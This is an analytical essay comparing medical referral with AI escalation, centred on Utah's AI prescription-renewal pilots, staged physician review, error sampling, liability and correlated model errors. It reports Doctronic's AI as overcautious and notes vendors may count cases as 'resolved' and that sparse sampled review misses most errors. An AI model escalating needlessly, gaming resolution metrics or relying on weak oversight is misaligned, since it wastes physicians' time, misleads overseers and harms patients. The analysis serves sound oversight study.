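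The AI must also escalate cases that are complex, fall outside guidelines or contain conflicting information, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agents in the *AgentAbstain* tests did worst when evidence conflicted, so a fixed rule for mismatched doses is safer than relying on the model's judgement.

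In May the office proposed more fixed rules in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and other warning signs, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Some patients would also have to see a physician after a set time, even if they seemed well. Patients on one diuretic would have that visit, with a blood test, at about day 90. The office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, taken off the list.

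These rules work only if the AI has the relevant facts. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney tests or a hospital doctor's recent notes. A patient who doesn't know her kidneys have got worse may answer every question honestly and get a renewal she shouldn't have. The memo says the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list in Doctronic's contract includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo describes kidney tests as relevant.

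The office decided not to require access to full medical records. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without them, and that a strict rule would exclude patients with no regular doctor, perhaps 22% of adults in Utah. Doctronic would instead have to recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and note why any patient declined. The office concedes in the memo that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and past records matter most in chronic illness. Similarly, according to a comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can check the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

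Nolla's app calculates a severity score from photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor.

### From full review to a sample

Doctronic and Nolla both reduce their physicians' checks in three stages. The table draws on Doctronic's contract and, for Nolla's pilot, on Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

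| Physician's check | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, the patient may have taken the first pills before anyone notices the mistake. In the third, most wrong prescriptions never reach a reviewer.

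A physician sees every case the AI escalates and will notice needless escalations without a separate check. Missed escalations are among the cases the AI handles itself. Patients and pharmacists will report some of them, but a patient whose potassium is slowly rising feels nothing and so has nothing to report. Once full review ends, the only way to find unnoticed errors and estimate how common they are is for physicians to check a random sample of the cases the AI handles itself.

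Physicians can learn little from a small sample in any one week. If 1% of kept cases are wrong and physicians check 50 a week, the sample will contain no errors in about 60% of weeks (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

| Share of kept cases that are wrong | Weeks with no error in the sample | Errors in a year's samples, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 26 |
| 2% | 36.4% | 52 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 130 |

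If a software update doubled the error rate from 1% to 2%, the average four-week sample would contain four errors instead of two. But even at the old rate, about one sample in seven would contain four or more errors by chance. The difference would be clear after a year, but by then the AI would have issued many more wrong prescriptions.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A physician who has approved hundreds of good renewals may start to skim, as users of coding agents do. If reviewers missed half the errors, they would find none in 78% of weeks at a 1% error rate. Doctronic could learn more from the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of blood thinner renewals than of eye drop renewals, then weighting the results to estimate the overall error rate.

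Full review can also miss rare dangers. If an error affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't occur among Nolla's first 500 patients and a 29% chance that it won't occur among Doctronic's first 1,250.

### How often physicians agreed with the AI

In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when physicians still approved every renewal, the AI recommended renewing 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

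Between 3% and 9% of the cases that the AI did not escalate were therefore missed escalations, depending on whether one physician's doubt is enough to count. The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also checked the approved renewals and objected to one in ten, both would have approved only about 82%.

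According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair standard, since no gatekeeper can match every doctor when doctors differ. But if most requests are routine, a program can reach a high agreement rate without being good at spotting the exceptions. If 91% of requests were fit for renewal, a program that approved everything would reach 91% too.

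To find out whether the AI escalates the right patients, the state would need to know how often physicians renewed the prescription unchanged in the 28% of cases that were escalated. If that rate is also about 91%, the AI was sorting patients no better than chance. Doctronic's monthly reports must include agreement rates for the refusals that physicians reviewed, so the state may already have some of this information. Its slides describe the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Overcaution is a sensible way for a new gatekeeper to err, but it uses physician time that the pilot was supposed to save.

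The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did, and the case would count as agreement.

After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the disagreements between physicians and the AI as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

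The companies' own figures are higher but less relevant. Doctronic says its AI matches clinicians 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). That figure comes from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits, not prescription renewals, and Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same visits. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations, but that figure doesn't measure how often the AI treated someone it should have referred.

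### Fees and liability

Doctronic set an initial price of $4 per renewal, according to Gizmodo, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. How these prices affect escalation depends on who pays for the physician. Suppose each escalated renewal takes $10 of a physician's time. If Doctronic pays for that time, it earns $4 on a renewal the AI handles alone and loses $6 on one it escalates. But Doctronic also sells video visits for $39. If escalated patients had to buy one and the physician received $30 of the price, Doctronic would keep $9 per escalation, more than twice the renewal fee.

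If Nolla pays physicians out of its subscriptions, it has the same reason that an English fundholder had to keep cases rather than refer them. Neither company gains much by keeping cases while a physician has to check them all. The incentive grows stronger in the third stage, when the checks are also weakest.

Liability could counteract it. Utah has waived only the division's power to punish the companies for conduct the agreements allow, so patients can still sue. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same arrangement for a third company, Legion Health, whose AI can renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

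Doctronic, however, stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also limited any claim to $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld that limit, Doctronic would have paid $200 for a bleed that cost a patient $50,000, or 0.4% of the damage, which is a very small *k* in the threshold formula. In its May memo, the office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals under the pilot. The state's later slides list changes to clarify liability among the pilot's improvements.

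Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), prohibits Nolla from disclaiming or limiting its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. It also required Nolla to submit its terms to the office before launch.

Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so an injured patient is more likely to be compensated. But insurance moves the cost of an error to the insurer, so it deters bad renewals only if the premium rises with the number of claims. Even then, a patient who never learns that the AI should have escalated her case will not make a claim.

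### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after it launched, argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that it had no financial interest in the result, and that a physician was still checking every renewal. The physician checks are a good reason not to stop the first stage, but they don't address the board's objection to the later stages, which allow AI renewals without a physician's approval. For those, the state relies on its power to cancel the pilot and on a promise that each stage must be shown to be safe before the next begins.

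The American College of Physicians says that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. According to Sunil, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is not necessarily against AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

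Some of these critics compare the AI with a doctor who thinks carefully about each refill, but the office's memo describes a covering doctor who works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Other patients run out of pills, and a late refill can also do harm. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

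### Measuring what happens to patients

No one yet knows whether the AI is better or worse than that alternative. The published figures compare its recommendations with physicians' opinions but don't include how many patients later had a stroke or stopped taking their medicine. Doctronic must report harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. Three months into the pilot, the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help at night and in other languages.

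People who choose an AI prescriber may also be healthier or more organised than those who don't, or have more trouble getting an appointment. The office acknowledges this bias. It could avoid the problem by randomly offering some volunteers the AI and others a quick renewal from a physician, then checking hospital and pharmacy records for both groups after a year. An outside evaluation of Doctronic's pilot has begun.

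Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027. A wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner, so even excellent results from the pilot would be weak evidence that an AI can safely renew riskier drugs.

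## Where the comparison with medicine holds and where it fails

The nine cases differ in who pays for the specialist, who suffers from errors and whether the payment encourages the gatekeeper to refer cases or keep them. For the AI services, the table gives the effect of payment that theory predicts, because nobody has yet measured the actual effect.

| Case | Gatekeeper | Who pays for the specialist | Who mainly bears errors | Which way pay pushes | What was measured |
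|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cancer referral | GP | NHS | Patient | Neither way | Cancers found, deaths |
| Fundholding | GP practice | The practice's budget | Patient | Keep more | Planned admissions |
| Ontario, Norway, Copenhagen | Family doctor | Public system | Patient | Flat pay: refer more. Fees: mostly keep more | Referrals |
| Paid advice in England | GP | NHS | Patient | Ask more | Requests, "diversions" |
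| Language models in tests | Model | Nobody | Nobody | No pay, but training can reward guessing | Choices to act or escalate |
| ChatGPT's router | Router | OpenAI | User | Keep more | Use of reasoning models |
| Customer-service agents | AI agent | Client business | Customer and business | Keep more | "Resolutions" |
| Coding agents | Agent or fixed rule | User, in time | User | Unclear | Approvals, interruptions |
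| Utah's prescribers | AI prescriber | Unclear | Patient | Probably keep more | Physicians' agreement |

Most of these measures count the cases that a gatekeeper passed on or closed, and few show whether the gatekeeper was right to keep the rest. Exceptions include tests with imaginary patients, records from England of people with alarm symptoms, and the first stages of Utah's pilots, when physicians check every prescription.

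### What carries over

The threshold formula works for both doctors and programs because it uses only costs and chances of success. In both fields, discrimination, the ability to tell which cases need escalating, also has to be measured separately from the threshold for escalating them. English practices whose urgent referrals often found cancer had GPs who were more reluctant to refer, rather than more skilled, and the two best agents in the *AgentAbstain* tests differed mainly in how readily they stopped.

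People also game the measures in similar ways. GP practices about to become fundholders inflated the admissions used to set their budgets, and a chatbot vendor may count a case as resolved when the customer has given up.

The effect of pay is less certain to carry over. In medicine, pay usually moved decisions in the predicted direction, but only slightly. For example, planned admissions fell by 3% under fundholding. Habit, conscience and colleagues' opinions probably limited how much doctors responded to pay. A company can change every decision its model makes by changing one setting, so pay could affect an AI service far more than it affects GPs.

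### Who responds to the incentive

A GP receives the payment, decides whether to refer and is accountable for that decision. In an AI service, the vendor receives the payment, but training, instructions and settings determine what the model does. A fee per resolution therefore affects conversations only once someone at the vendor changes the model or its rules, or chooses a new model because it closes more cases.

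An AI gatekeeper is easier to check than a doctor. A client could ask a vendor's model the same 1,000 questions before and after a price change and compare how often it escalates.

A developer can also change a model's threshold quickly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju changed GPT-5-mini's by stating the cost of errors in its instructions. English GPs, by contrast, were still adjusting in the second year after fundholding ended.

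A model's behaviour can change without warning. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well models apply rules with exceptions, such as those that decide whether an applicant is eligible or a claim is covered. Several results did not repeat six weeks later under the same conditions, although nobody had announced a new version. Medical licensing relies on doctors staying much the same from month to month, but an AI gatekeeper's test results may apply only to the version tested.

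Licensing and professional duty also restrain doctors, and a model has no direct equivalent of either. A doctor who withholds referrals to save money can lose her licence and may feel that she has betrayed her patients. Contracts and courts have to restrain an AI prescriber instead, and the vendor may write the contract, as Doctronic did when it capped patients' claims.

A GP will also probably see her patient again, while a front-line model often never receives feedback on the outcome. But feedback does not always correct a gatekeeper's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how sensitive they were to a drug. The patients were all equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results.

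### When a stronger model makes the same mistakes

In the threshold formula, *q*, the specialist's chance of being right, should be measured on the cases the gatekeeper would get wrong. It can be much lower on those cases than the specialist's average accuracy.

Suppose a small model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a large one gets 950. If their errors are unrelated, the large model will correctly answer about 95 of the 100 questions that the small one gets wrong. But if 40 of the large model's 50 errors are among those 100, it will answer only 60 of them correctly. Shaikh's larger coding model solved slightly less than 60% of the tasks that the smaller one failed.

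A hospital specialist usually has different training from the GP and can examine the patient and order other tests, whereas two language models may have learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

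*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap model called Jev with three language models that cost 16 to 325 times as much, using them all to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to Jev's, they would have done so about 50% of the time. Escalation saved money, but even with the best possible thresholds, passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than using the best single model. Some of the shared "errors" may be disagreements with the human graders' unwritten conventions, which would exaggerate the overlap.

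There is also a hard limit on what escalation between models can achieve. If every available model gets a question wrong, no choice among their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes this as

accuracy ≤ 1 − *β*

where *β* is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed 5.2%, so no router or cascade could have exceeded 94.8%.

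Comparing models two at a time does not reveal *β*. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair shares exactly one failure.

| | Model A fails | Model B fails | Model C fails | All three fail | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of models | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Second set of models | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None | 100% |

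The pairs overlap equally in both sets, but only the second set can answer everything. Even then, a router has to pick the right model. Chen found that, on a mix of tests, a perfect router could have beaten the best of 15 models by 4.4 percentage points, but trained routers captured almost none of that gain.

The overlap also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). Claude and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 for Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A company that wants one model to catch another's errors therefore has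 to measure the overlap on its own cases.

A human may be a useful specialist for the same reason, even without being more accurate. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled doctors' errors. They propose that hospitals count four outcomes before adopting an AI: doctor and AI both right, only the doctor wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong.

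In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The total error rate is 9.5% for the doctor and 7.5% for the AI, but someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be wrong only 1.5% of the time. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), less than half the rate in the example.

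Proving that errors are unrelated takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At these error rates, a doctor and an AI with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Whether a human improves the AI's answer

Doctors refer patients to specialists because they assume the specialist knows more, but on a growing number of medical questions, the AI does better than the doctor who would review its answer. In one study of emergency diagnoses, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

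Other studies tested doctors who could see the AI's answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave written kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) covered diseases of the voice box. *From Tool to Teammate* gave 70 clinicians general diagnostic problems.

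| Correct diagnoses | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases (correct diagnosis among the top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Voice-box diseases | 49.8% | 56.8% | 71.4% |
| General diagnostic problems | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

The AI helped the clinicians in each study, but clinicians using it scored lower than the AI alone, though in the general study that difference could be due to chance. In the kidney trial, the doctors' main mistake was ignoring good advice. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases that a doctor had first got wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 diagnoses that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

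Doctors can also follow bad advice. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model cut physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes radiologists whose accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI misread the scans.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers one explanation for why more information can make a decision worse. People may forget they and the AI are relying on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor starts with no view either way, and a scan makes her 75% sure of a tumour. An AI that has read only the same scan is also 75% sure, so its opinion may add little or nothing. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will count the scan twice and become 90% sure.

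*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of 420 papers, found the same overall pattern. The researchers used AI agents to collect experiments on people working with generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, so an average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone. That figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the same researchers' 2024 review found that adding AI helped when the human was better, and that adding a human made results worse when the AI was better.

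These results are a stronger argument against having humans review everything than against escalation. In most of these experiments a person decided every case with the AI's help, whereas an AI that escalates decides most cases alone and leaves the rest to a person. Someone who is less accurate than the model overall can still do better than it on the few cases where it is unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when humans and AI divided the work, though they call this analysis exploratory. Research on escalation needs to compare the human and the AI on the escalated cases alone, and the published averages don't show that comparison.

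Tidy case descriptions may also overstate the AI's ability. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Some of those models are probably out of date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, and that clinicians' plans are more practical and cost-effective.

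In a trial with real patients in Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave an AI adviser to about half of 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of GPs there. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Experts rated 92% of a sample of the AI's most serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the human check.

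### Escalating for authority instead of skill

If a human costs more than the model and is no more accurate, the threshold formula never leads to escalation. Many services would still want a human to approve a large refund or the deletion of a database. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish two jobs for the human: preventing unintended harm, an idea from aviation, and authorising consequential actions, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. Only the first job requires the human to spot errors.

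One way to include authority in the formula is to add a cost *A* for acting without permission, even when the action turns out to be right. The gatekeeper should then escalate when

*p* < *q* − (*c* − *e* − *A*)/*L*

Suppose an unauthorised refund costs the phone company $20 in lost trust and trouble with its auditors. If its other costs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.941 to 1.041, so the model should escalate even when it is certain. Any *A* above $11.80 pushes the threshold past 1. Some people would object that a person's right to decide should not be weighed against costs at all, in which case the model's confidence is irrelevant whatever the value of *A*.

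Some medical AI systems already escalate for this reason. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, an AI that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment plan until a physician has reviewed it, however clear the case. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. When these agents asked for human review despite being more than 90% confident, they did so mostly because they rated the risk as high or critical.

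An AI may also need consent, and the right person to give it may not be an expert. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person it affects. A physician in Utah can approve a prescription renewal, but only the patient can agree to have an AI handle it. A coding agent's user often has both roles, which is one reason for the agent to ask even when the user is the weaker programmer.

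A human decision-maker can also give an injured person someone to hold responsible. But *Humanwashing* (2026) warns that organisations can use a nominal human check to excuse a flawed system and avoid blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says real control requires a system that responds to the human's reasons and a person who understood the system and could influence it. A user who clicks "approve" on a command she can't read meets neither condition.

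A company therefore needs to judge the two kinds of escalation differently. When a model escalates for a human's skill, the company can check whether the human's answers were more accurate than the model's would have been. When it escalates for a human's authority, the company should check that the human has enough time and information to refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends reserving approval requests for consequential actions.

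Approving an AI's work can also make the human worse at doing that work. While a hospital specialist gains practice from every referral, people who mostly supervise automation get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they then become less able to step in when something goes wrong.

### For and against using the medical model

Medicine has evidence that the AI industry does not yet have. Health systems have changed doctors' pay, moved referral thresholds and abolished budgets, and researchers have followed the results for years. Medicine also has ways of supervising people who are competent but not fully independent. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions proposals to supervise patient-facing AI much as health systems supervise advanced practice practitioners, such as nurses who can diagnose and prescribe. Utah's pilots,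 which reduce physicians' checks in stages, resemble this arrangement.

The main objection to the medical model is that it puts the specialist above the gatekeeper. An AI service built this way may send correct answers to a less accurate human, or pay for a stronger model that repeats the weaker one's errors. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* found that its team of agents did better with the most advanced models in the first tier, whereas the usual design starts with cheap ones. This arrangement costs more to run, and the gain was only a little over 2%. Still, it shows that a system can copy a hospital's hierarchy without putting its weakest member first.

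Safety engineering may be a better guide than medicine for choosing who should receive a case. In a 1986 experiment that Amoei and colleagues describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. The medical evidence is more useful for deciding how many cases to pass on and for predicting how payment might change that number.
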